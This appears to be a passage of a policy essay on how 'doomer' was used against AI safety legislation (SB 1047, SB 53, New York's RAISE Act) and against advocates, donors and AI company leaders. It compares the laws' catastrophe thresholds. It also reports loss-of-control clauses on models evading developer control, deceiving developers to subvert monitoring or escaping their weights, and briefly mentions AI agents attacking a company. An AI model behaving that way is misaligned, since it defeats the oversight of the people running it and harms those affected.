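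Newsom's veto message faintly echoes Lofgren's complaint. He wrote of "actual threats" and "demonstrable risks", which seemed to imply that SB 1047 addressed some other kind, and Lofgren praised the veto by saying that AI rules should rest on "empirical data". But she had faulted the bill for focusing on the wrong dangers, while Newsom accepted the danger of catastrophe and said that the bill might give the public a false sense of security about it. His message offers little support to accelerationists who think the danger is negligible.

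Supporters doubted that these were his real reasons. Astral Codex Ten argued that hardly anyone wanted small models regulated, and suggested that Newsom was repaying Ron Conway, a wealthy investor and donor who had reportedly lobbied against the bill. The veto message can't settle whether that is true or whether the talk of doomers affected him, since a governor would be unlikely to admit it in a public letter.

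The label had nevertheless changed how people sorted one another. On a Lawfare podcast after the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier said that SB 1047 "became a litmus test", with supporters presumed to belong to a particular camp. This is the label in its position sense. Ball himself offered a counterexample, noting that more than a hundred members of the actors' union had backed the bill and that some of them dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who supported the bill, made a similar point in *In Support of SB 1047*, writing that nobody needed to be a "Yudkowskyan doomer" to support it.

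Ball's tone had softened by then. He called the AI safety movement a long-term friend of people who want technological progress and suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency requirements and whistleblower protections.

### SB 53 and the 2026 race for Congress

Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, included two measures Ball had suggested, transparency and whistleblower protection. It is unclear how much opponents used "doomer" against that bill. Some of the sharpest attacks of the period came after the signing, in October 2025, and targeted advocacy groups. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes.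 These allegations repeated the 2024 charge about affiliation, whether or not they used the word "doomer".

In the November 2026 election for Pelosi's seat, Wiener's opponent was another Democrat, the San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan. She had Pelosi's endorsement and also wanted to rein in AI (Pho, 2026, *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*). Nobody prominent appears to have repeated the old charge that Wiener was a doomer during the campaign, though a post or mailer could have escaped notice. This may be because neither candidate opposed regulation. By September, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate had endorsed or spent money on about two dozen Democrats, and Chan was not among those The New Republic named.

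At a debate on October 13, Chan instead suggested that Wiener was too close to the AI industry, asking how voters could trust him to regulate AI "with integrity, and not just placate the industry" (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). She was referring to the millions of dollars that AI-backed groups had spent to support him. Public First Action, which Anthropic helps to fund, had reportedly just added another $3 million (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Wiener replied that he was the only candidate who had regulated the industry.

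Local critics made a broader version of Chan's argument. The Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network’s Choice*, published on October 29, objected that much of Wiener's money came from San Francisco's "tech moguls". His campaign had also annoyed Pelosi in August by launching an AI chatbot that parodied Chan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to replace Pelosi enters the AI group chat* (2026). Although he quickly withdrew the chatbot, releasing it would have made "decel" a poor description of him.

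Chan conceded on November 4, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Wiener was leading 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. The headline of Pho's *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* (2026), published the following week, claims an affiliation that Public First Action's spending supports. Chan had cited the same spending as a reason to think Wiener would be lenient with AI companies.

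## The catastrophic-harm thresholds that gave the charge its grounds

Writers who called SB 1047 a doomsday bill in 2024 had some support in its text, which dealt with mass casualties, weapons and AI systems that commit crimes with little human supervision. SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept to roughly the same subjects.

### The best evidence for the label

The clauses about loss of control are the strongest evidence that the label fits. Loss of control means that an AI system no longer does what its operators want and they can't easily stop it. People who expect AI to end humanity usually have something like this in mind.

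The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made developers meet the shutdown requirement before they began training a model. Their safety plans would have had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another powerful model in a dangerous way. Developers would also have had to report certain incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, including the "escape" of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it behaves) and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".

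SB 53 is more explicit. It opens with findings, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in which the legislature lists "loss of control" beside hacking and biological attacks. Large developers must publish how they handle the risk of a model getting around their oversight. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Few people outside AI safety research worry about models deceiving their makers, so the idea for this clause probably came from people who do.

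The discussion around SB 1047 went further than the bill itself. A California State Assembly committee opened its June 2024 analysis with a letter from employees of AI companies that named loss of control and human extinction among the risks. After the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said in a statement published by the California State Senate that experts had warned of "catastrophic threats to society" that might arrive quickly.

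An opponent could reasonably conclude from this that people who fear extinction supplied some of the bills' ideas. But to show that the bills are doomer legislation, she would need to show that they make sense only if those people are right. Whether that is true depends on what the bills count as a catastrophe.

### The four definitions

Each definition has two parts, an amount of harm and a list of ways an AI model can cause it, and a harm must satisfy both. Summaries can obscure this. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the ways of causing harm as parallel items, as though any one of them were enough. It also gives the figure as 50 or more people, when the law requires more than 50.

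The RAISE Act has two rows in the table below because the legislature passed it in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) and replaced its definitions in the 2026 amendment. The computing figures count individual arithmetic operations, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| Text | Amount of harm | How the model must be involved | Developers covered |
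|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (mass casualties only); a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that the model conducts or gives precise instructions for; serious crime by a model under limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity | Those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or retrain such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million |
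| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Expert-level help with one of those weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; a model evading the control of its developer or user | Those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties require annual revenue above $500 million |
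| RAISE Act as passed (2025) | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | One of those weapons; serious crime by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Those who have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |

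SB 1047 has the loosest threshold of the four. Its definitions set no minimum number of people for "mass casualties", so a court might have had to decide whether a dozen deaths were enough. The clause on harms of "comparable severity" left room for dangers nobody had thought of yet, and legislators dropped it from the later laws.

An earlier draft came closer to fitting the "doomer" label. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the April 2024 version of the bill used the same $500 million figure but applied it to a "hazardous capability", meaning harm a model could enable, whether or not anyone ever used it that way. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" about a model only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility of such a capability. Proving that something is impossible is very hard, but someone who thought one mistake might end the world could still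 insist on it. By August the legislature had settled for "reasonable care" against "unreasonable risk", terms that lawyers also use for everyday hazards such as ladders and swimming pools.

New York's original bill borrowed from the same tradition. If another person used a model to do harm, the bill treated the harm as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

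### One cyberattack under all four texts

Suppose a cyberattack on a power grid seriously injures 60 people and causes $700 million in property damage, but kills nobody. Suppose also that all four texts cover the company that trained the AI model involved. Whether the incident meets a text's definition depends partly on who carried out the attack.

If a hacker attacked a power grid himself, following precise instructions that he got from the model and couldn't have found elsewhere, only SB 1047 would cover the attack. A power grid is critical infrastructure, and the bill applies even if the model only provides precise instructions. The damage exceeds the $500 million threshold, so it doesn't matter whether 60 injuries count as "mass casualties".

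The hacker's attack falls below both harm thresholds in New York's original bill. It meets the casualty threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, but it doesn't cause harm in any of the ways those laws list, because a person directed the attack and the model never evaded anyone's control. Even a hacker who used a model's advice to black out every hospital in the state, causing far more harm than the thresholds require, would fall outside both laws as long as he directed the attack himself.

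If the model carried out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, SB 1047 still covers it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act now cover it too, assuming the risk was foreseeable and material, because the model conducted the cyberattack alone and it seriously injured more than 50 people. New York's original bill still does not, since the 60 injuries are below its threshold of 100 and the $700 million in damage is below its threshold of $1 billion.

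| | Hacker follows the model's instructions | Model attacks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act as passed | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as amended | Not covered | Covered |

If the model's own attack injured 40 people instead of 60, only SB 1047 would cover it. If the losses came from several separate attacks, SB 1047 would add them together because its cyber clause includes a "series of cyberattacks", but SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident.

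New York's amendments weakened the bill in most respects, for example by cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. But they also lowered the casualty figure from 100 people to 51, so the law now counts smaller disasters than the original bill did. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amendment as aligning some key definitions with California's SB 53. The lower figure therefore probably reflects Hochul's wish to match California rather than a change in anyone's expectations about the end of the world.

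Judging by the cyberattack definitions alone, "doomer" fits SB 53 somewhat better than SB 1047, even though SB 53 is the milder law and SB 1047 is the one cast as the doomer bill, with its successors as the sensible ones. SB 1047 covered ordinary criminals who use AI as a tool, while SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful supervision or evades control, which is closer to the scenario that worries people like Yudkowsky.

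SB 1047 demanded much more of developers than SB 53 did, and its demands probably alarmed companies more than its definitions did. For example, SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they could. The final law's list of topics that companies must address doesn't mention shutdown.

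### From a threshold to a belief

None of these definitions requires anything close to extinction. Fifty-one people are about one in every 160 million people alive, and a serious coach crash could injure that many.

Congress has used figures in this range in laws about disasters unrelated to AI, which people can support without fearing human extinction. The Multiparty, Multiforum Trial Jurisdiction Act of 2002 lets federal courts hear lawsuits over a single accident, such as an air crash, if at least 75 people died at one location. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act has the government share insurers' losses from terrorism only if the industry's losses for the year exceed $200 million.

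Congress passed those laws after planes had crashed and terrorists had struck, so the numbers in them applied to known kinds of events. The similarity shows that the size of the harm in the AI bills is ordinary, but it can't show that the causes of that harm are ordinary too.

A low threshold doesn't prove that a bill's author is unworried about extinction, either. Someone who expects an AI takeover might want companies to report a loss of control that injures 60 people because she thinks the next one could be much worse. The same clause could appeal to an engineer who has never thought about extinction but has watched a software agent ignore an instruction to stop. The clause is therefore weak evidence of whether its author fears extinction.

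High thresholds also make a law narrower, which doesn't fit well with the claim that doomers want to regulate everything. Under SB 53, a company's safety framework doesn't need to cover discrimination, fraud by a human scammer or fake pornography. The law also lists the ways a catastrophic harm can come about, and this list narrows it even more than the numerical threshold does. If a model gave patients bad advice about doses and 300 of them died, that would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, because the model didn't build a weapon, commit any of the listed crimes or escape anyone's control.

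Legislators could have made SB 1047 sound less like a doomsday bill by extending it to cover misinformation and discrimination, but it would then have regulated far more of the industry. Opponents who complained that the bill was both too broad and fixated on exotic dangers could do so honestly, since a bill can cover the wrong things and also burden companies too heavily. But fixing one of these problems would probably have made the other worse.

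Amendments in the legislature narrowed SB 53 further. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, they exempted lawful activity by the federal government and losses in share value, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. New York also excludes share losses, so a frightening demonstration that cut a company's market value by a billion dollars would not count as a catastrophe in either state.

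The laws also reach few companies. Developers above New York's revenue threshold, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by January 1, 2027, through a portal the state has opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law. They thereby partly conceded Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that a small model could be as dangerous as a large one. Someone who thought catastrophe was both likely and close would find it hard to put off regulating those models.

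### The objection that the harms are hypothetical

Many opponents argued instead that legislators shouldn't write laws about harms that have never happened, an objection that doesn't depend on what anyone believes about extinction. The bluntest version is in the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and its allies. It calls the harms "entirely theoretical" and argues that there were no real-world examples of people misusing such models to cause mass casualties.

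This is a reason for caution. A legislature that acts before the first disaster has to guess which precautions would prevent it, and companies pay for those precautions whether or not the guess was right. But the lack of a past disaster is weak evidence about models that nobody has built yet, and a legislature that waits for a disaster learns from it only after the harm is done.

NetChoice then cited academic research which concluded that large language models "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they can't acquire new skills on their own. Even if that's right, it addresses the risk of extinction, which SB 1047 didn't rely on, rather than the mass casualties that the letter starts with. A model that never learns anything after its training could still explain how to make a nerve agent, if the training had taught it how.

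Representative Zoe Lofgren made a stronger argument in her letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats released. She pointed out that developers had no standardized tests to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm, and she objected to a bill that made them liable despite this uncertainty. Someone with a very high P(doom) could agree with her, since fearing a danger doesn't give developers a way to test for it.

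Her objection has much less force against SB 53, under which each large developer chooses and publishes its own thresholds, but a company can choose thresholds that are too lax. The state can penalize the company for breaking its own rules, but the law sets no common standard for how strict those rules should be.

Other critics wanted legislators to start with more immediate harms. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher, told Reason that it "almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this", and suggested a narrower bill about "specific near-term harms". Wiener replied, according to Kohler, that other bills already dealt with many of those. If so, the legislature didn't have to choose between present and future harms, and the remaining dispute is whether the future ones were likely enough to justify their own bill.

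Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts pointed to the potential for serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years", or between 2025 and 2027, according to Kohler. A company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product when the result is a law that binds it, though people who accept Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers argument would reply that such laws hurt smaller rivals more. The forecast is hard to refute because the potential for misuse could exist for years without anyone exploiting it.

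The best experimental evidence on biology gives the skeptics some support. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave people no statistically significant "uplift" in biology, meaning an advantage over working without them. This is a reason to doubt that the models available when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act could give an amateur much help in making a biological weapon. But the trial may have missed a modest effect, and it didn't test the more capable models released since. It also doesn't bear on the cyberattack clauses, because a model's skill at laboratory work may differ greatly from its skill at breaking into computers.

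## White House officials and the claim of a funded "doomer" movement

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, argued that a few rich donors had paid for much of the public's fear of AI, and that one AI company was exploiting that fear. Opponents who say that AI bills guard against imaginary harms can use this argument to explain why so many people support the bills. It applies the affiliation sense of "doomer" to a whole movement. A voter who accepts it can dismiss an advocate because of who funds her group, without asking what she believes or what her bill does.

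Sacks's earlier argument was mostly about predictions, which can be checked against later events. In August 2025 he posted on X about the state of AI, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, treated the post as his entry into the "doomer" debate. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, later summarized his view as a "goldilocks" situation, in which AI had neither destroyed humanity nor replaced most workers and was improving gradually while several companies competed.

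But he had already begun to question Anthropic's motives. On the All-In podcast in May 2025, he called loss of control and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about", but said the company was exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. He suspected an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan site.

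### From Anthropic to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature" in an October 2025 essay, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Sacks replied on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

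Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Sacks claims that Anthropic does this by frightening the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares this to the meat industry. Chicago's big meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe, and in 1906 they got the Treasury to keep paying for it while smaller competitors came under the same rules. The fact that the packers gained doesn't show whether the meat needed inspecting, and a rule that Anthropic profits from could likewise be worth having.

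Anthropic did influence state law. It was the only major AI laboratory to back California's SB 53, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). But the claim that it was "principally responsible" is hard to reconcile with its request the year before that Scott Wiener weaken SB 1047, a much stricter bill he had introduced. A company that wanted burdensome rules to hurt its rivals would presumably have welcomed the stricter bill.

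Albergotti thought that Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "aren't faking it". He based this on his long experience of judging what companies say, which a skeptic needn't accept as evidence. He also quoted Liron Shapira, the self-described doomer who hosts Doom Debates. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned, but thought this made the company hypocritical because it keeps building the technology it fears.

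Sacks's October post didn't call anyone a doomer, and using the word to mean someone who expects an AI catastrophe would have weakened his charge. That belief would give Anthropic's leaders a reason to ask for regulation even when it costs them money. If they only use the fear as a lobbying strategy, they aren't doomers in this sense. A movement could contain both kinds of people, as in Marc Andreessen's story about Baptists and bootleggers, but an accuser should then say which kind he means.

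Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, focused more on the movement. Sharing one of Sacks's posts that week, he wrote that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. According to Nolan, he criticized the "AI safety industrial complex", whose members he said wanted to "sneak in" national AI rules through California. "Sneak" is unfair, because legislators had voted on SB 53 in public. His better point is that a law in the state where many AI companies work can affect what they do everywhere.

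That point also supports preemption, which the administration was pursuing at the time. Quartz reported that Amodei had called an earlier proposal to stop states from regulating AI "too blunt" and that Congress had dropped it from that summer's budget bill. In December Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. The claim about donors helps the case for such an order, because overriding a state's law looks less like overriding its voters if a few billionaires were behind the law. Sacks also argued that companies would struggle with a "patchwork" of state rules, which doesn't depend on who funded the laws' supporters.

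In November, Sacks combined the two charges under a new name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) described Sacks's target as a network of effective altruist billionaires, including Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Sacks argued that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured and that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. He cited a poll in which people in China were much more positive about AI than Americans were, though attitudes in two countries can differ for many reasons other than donors' influence.

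The phrase echoes "military-industrial complex", a name for the shared interests of generals and weapons makers. It applies "doomer" to organizations, so a researcher at a funded think tank belongs to the complex even if she has never thought about human extinction. Sacks seems to have liked this kind of name. The LessWrong post *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* complains that he was always talking about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex".

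### What the $1 billion counts

Sacks's main source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She has mapped hundreds of organizations that she says promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, and estimates that these donors have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

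Weiss-Blatt published an earlier total of half a billion dollars, which she explained in Techdirt's *2023*. The total covered grants from 2014 to about the end of 2023. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grant-making organization, and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She took the figures from the funders' websites and from public databases of donations. She left out grants for work on AI and the labor market, privacy, fairness or disinformation.

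The difference between half a billion and a billion dollars depends on whether the total includes the Future of Life Institute. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that two existing totals, $500 million and $883 million, omitted the $665 million held by the institute. Adding it gave her roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which she summarized as "over $1 Billion". Fortune probably reported this total, though Roytburg doesn't show the calculation.

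The $665 million was a gift of cryptocurrency, judging by the title of an article in Weiss-Blatt's list of publications, and it presumably explains why Buterin is among the four main donors she names. It makes up more than half of the lower total. The billion also combines a gift that one institute received with grants already spent on research or lobbying, although money received has not necessarily been spent.

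Even if the billion-dollar total is accurate, it doesn't measure spending on propaganda, because it includes money for studying the risk. Roytburg noted that Open Philanthropy funds alignment research, which is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. To support the phrase "propaganda money", Sacks would need a separate figure for lobbying, publicity and campaigning, and evidence that this spending changed people's minds.

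Weiss-Blatt's evidence of dependence is stronger for particular groups. She reported in the Techdirt article that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. A group in that position would find it hard to defy its main donor. But this evidence concerns only one group, and a map of hundreds of groups can't show that they take instructions from the same people or even talk to each other.

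Ties to the "doomer" network don't show what a person believes. Weiss-Blatt wrote that many people who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause "did not actually believe AI poses an existential risk" and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. By her account, these signers supported a proposal from a group central to the network without being doomers themselves. Donors aren't a reliable guide to a group's politics either. She described Elon Musk as the source of nearly 90% of the institute's funds, yet Musk sided with Sacks in an online quarrel about Anthropic in October 2025.

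Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, denied that it was spreading doom. A spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but "also poses some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The reply fairly answers the charge of pessimism but doesn't address Sacks's complaint about how much influence the organization's money buys.

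Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt described. Weiss-Blatt calls it a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one. Both can be partly right, because a few people can fund hundreds of groups that disagree with each other, as two organizations backed by Tallinn did over SB 1047.

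Adelstein added that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss rather than extinction. This was a good reply in 2025, because if donors had spent a billion dollars to make the public fear extinction, they had largely failed. Polls in September 2026 looked different, but other events since then could explain the change.

His other argument, that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people worry about it, has held up better. Likewise, Leading the Future's wealthy donors don't make its arguments wrong.

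By August 2026 the accusation had extended to money not yet donated. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement asking the White House to slow their companies down. It estimated that well over $100 billion in equity pledged to philanthropy could become available once the companies sold shares to the public. Some of that will probably go to AI safety, but the estimate covers pledges to all causes, so it is not comparable to Weiss-Blatt's billion-dollar figure.

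### Sacks in 2026

In January 2026, Sacks warned that pessimism could cost America its lead in AI. Fortune (2026) connected this to an "AI doomer mindset", which it defined as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. Under that definition, someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment but no deaths could be a doomer.

Sacks left the czar's job in March but went on to chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. By April he had launched an AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reported that Moskovitz and Tallinn, the safety movement's most influential donors, had been early investors in Anthropic. This is the best evidence for treating the movement and the company as connected, because both men could gain from a law that favored Anthropic. That gives them a possible motive, but a critic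 would still have to show that they acted on it.

In August the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei on the All-In podcast, where Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that Amodei replied in a long post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a certain revenue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exempt such developers from their heaviest duties. In the argument that followed, Sacks wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted long delays and an advantage for China. His worry about delays applies better to a licensing agency than to either state law, because neither requires state approval before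 a company releases a model.

### The heads of AI companies become "doomers"

On September 8, 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a thread on X, saying that his employer and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. The thread was viewed more than 100 million times. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. On September 12 he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking companies to let outside evaluators inspect their work, to agree on common safety standards and checks on progress, and to support coordination between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace had to slow, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

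Coxon put the chance of extinction within the decade at 10%, according to Malone News, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance within ten years at more than 10%. Others can reasonably call both men gloomy for these estimates, and either might give a higher number over a longer period. But the best-known "doomers" of that month had not said that AI would probably destroy humanity.

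Conservative outlets applied the word more broadly. The Dossier, a newsletter, described the campaign to "pace the frontier" as the work of "AI doomers" who wanted control of the technology. It accused Amodei and Altman of seeking a duopoly, though at one point it distinguished "duopoly seekers" from "their allies in the AI doomer world". *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies* (Strom, 2026) included Democratic politicians, Barack Obama and the AI companies in the "AI doomer hype machine". Strom conceded that some of the dangers were real, but thought the chance of AI killing everyone was "vanishingly small" and preferred to make companies liable for the damage they cause.

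This was a large change in who counted as a doomer. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, journalists cast the directors as doomers and Altman as their opponent. Altman was now placed on the doomers' side, though he still ran a company that was trying to build the most powerful AI. By then the label had little to do with slowing AI down in practice, and some articles seemed to apply it to anyone who asked the government to do something about AI.

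Coverage of Trump's speeches and posts also used the word. The headline of Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, includes "Trump's war on AI doomers gets personal", and Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) began by saying that he had attacked "AI doomers". Trump himself preferred "hoax". On September 13 he blamed "negative forces" for bringing up "things that won't happen", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*. The next day he described the calls for regulation as a "sick conspiracy" and telephoned the All-In Summit, a conference run by Sacks and his fellow podcasters, to say that "the whole thing is a hoax".

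Calling something a hoax is a stronger accusation than calling someone a doomer, because it alleges deliberate deception rather than a possibly sincere mistake. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* quoted a post in which Trump also predicted that people would soon learn that AI's critics were "working for people" who didn't have the country's interests at heart. He named no donors and offered no evidence, and the description seems odd for Amodei and Altman, who run two of the country's most valuable AI companies.

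He was less absolute about policy. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reported that he told the summit "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently, and on September 21 he wrote that the Justice Department would "rein things in if we have to". In June, his Commerce Department had cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models because of security fears. Some conservatives also disliked his language. Despite its headline, PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) argued that talk of a "manufactured hoax" was unhelpful when the stakes were so high.

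Vice President JD Vance made the argument about regulatory capture. According to The Dossier, he asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation and suggested that the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" to protect those companies. The word "doomer" in that account is the newsletter's own. People on the left also ask Vance's question about large companies.

Sacks partly took Amodei at his word. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," he wrote on September 13, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He admitted that he couldn't see what they saw in their laboratories, but said that if they insisted on regulation first, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture, or that it was all "an election-season psyop".

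This is a reasonable test of sincerity, but a company can sincerely want to slow down and still fear that a competitor won't. Sacks thought no competitor was close enough to matter, but Anthropic and OpenAI were competing with each other, and an agreement between them to slow down may break antitrust law. He told them to stop pretending that the law needed to be suspended, but didn't explain how they could make such an agreement without legal risk.

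He also told them to stop pretending that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Affiliation matters a great deal when judging whether an inspector is independent of the company it inspects, but much less when someone uses it to rebut a forecast about AI.

The next day he told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run an AI company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity", and that Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Shapira had made nearly the same complaint from the opposite side a year earlier. None of these statements, as the outlets quoted them, includes the word "doomer", although the former Trump adviser had already popularized the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex".

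On his podcast, Sacks suggested that the reaction to Coxon's resignation was coordinated. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* made the case for this. It argued that someone had briefed the Wall Street Journal, because the newspaper published an exclusive about 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared. Three professional advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes, including Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025.

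These details make it likely that Coxon planned his announcement and that people who work on AI safety helped it spread. Most organized groups treat news they care about this way. The newsletter conceded that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post", and three early reposts can't account for 100 million views unless many other people also found the thread alarming.

thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, offered an argument against the marketing theory: AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and the most worried ones keep resigning so that they can speak. If a company wanted to sell the fear, it would presumably let them talk. Hubinger is a partial counterexample, since he gave his estimate publicly and stayed at Anthropic.

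By mid-September, the fear that AI could destroy humanity was too common for "doomer" to describe only a small movement. Townhall cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Donors may have helped to spread that view, but people also had a reason to worry that was unrelated to donor funding, because OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

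### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November and planned a series of AI bills for January. On the All-In podcast released on November 7, Sacks said it was "100%" certain that they would make a major push. His argument had shifted from who had paid for the fear of AI to what a government might do with it. He predicted that a federal department would have to approve frontier models and would use that power to suppress dissent, leaving the country with a "surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

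He had some reason to expect an agency, because Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for one that could block a model's release or order a shutdown. But Republicans were working on similar powers. Before the election, Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz had been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government block unsafe models, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act in the House. All of these politicians would count as doomers if the word refers to a policy position.

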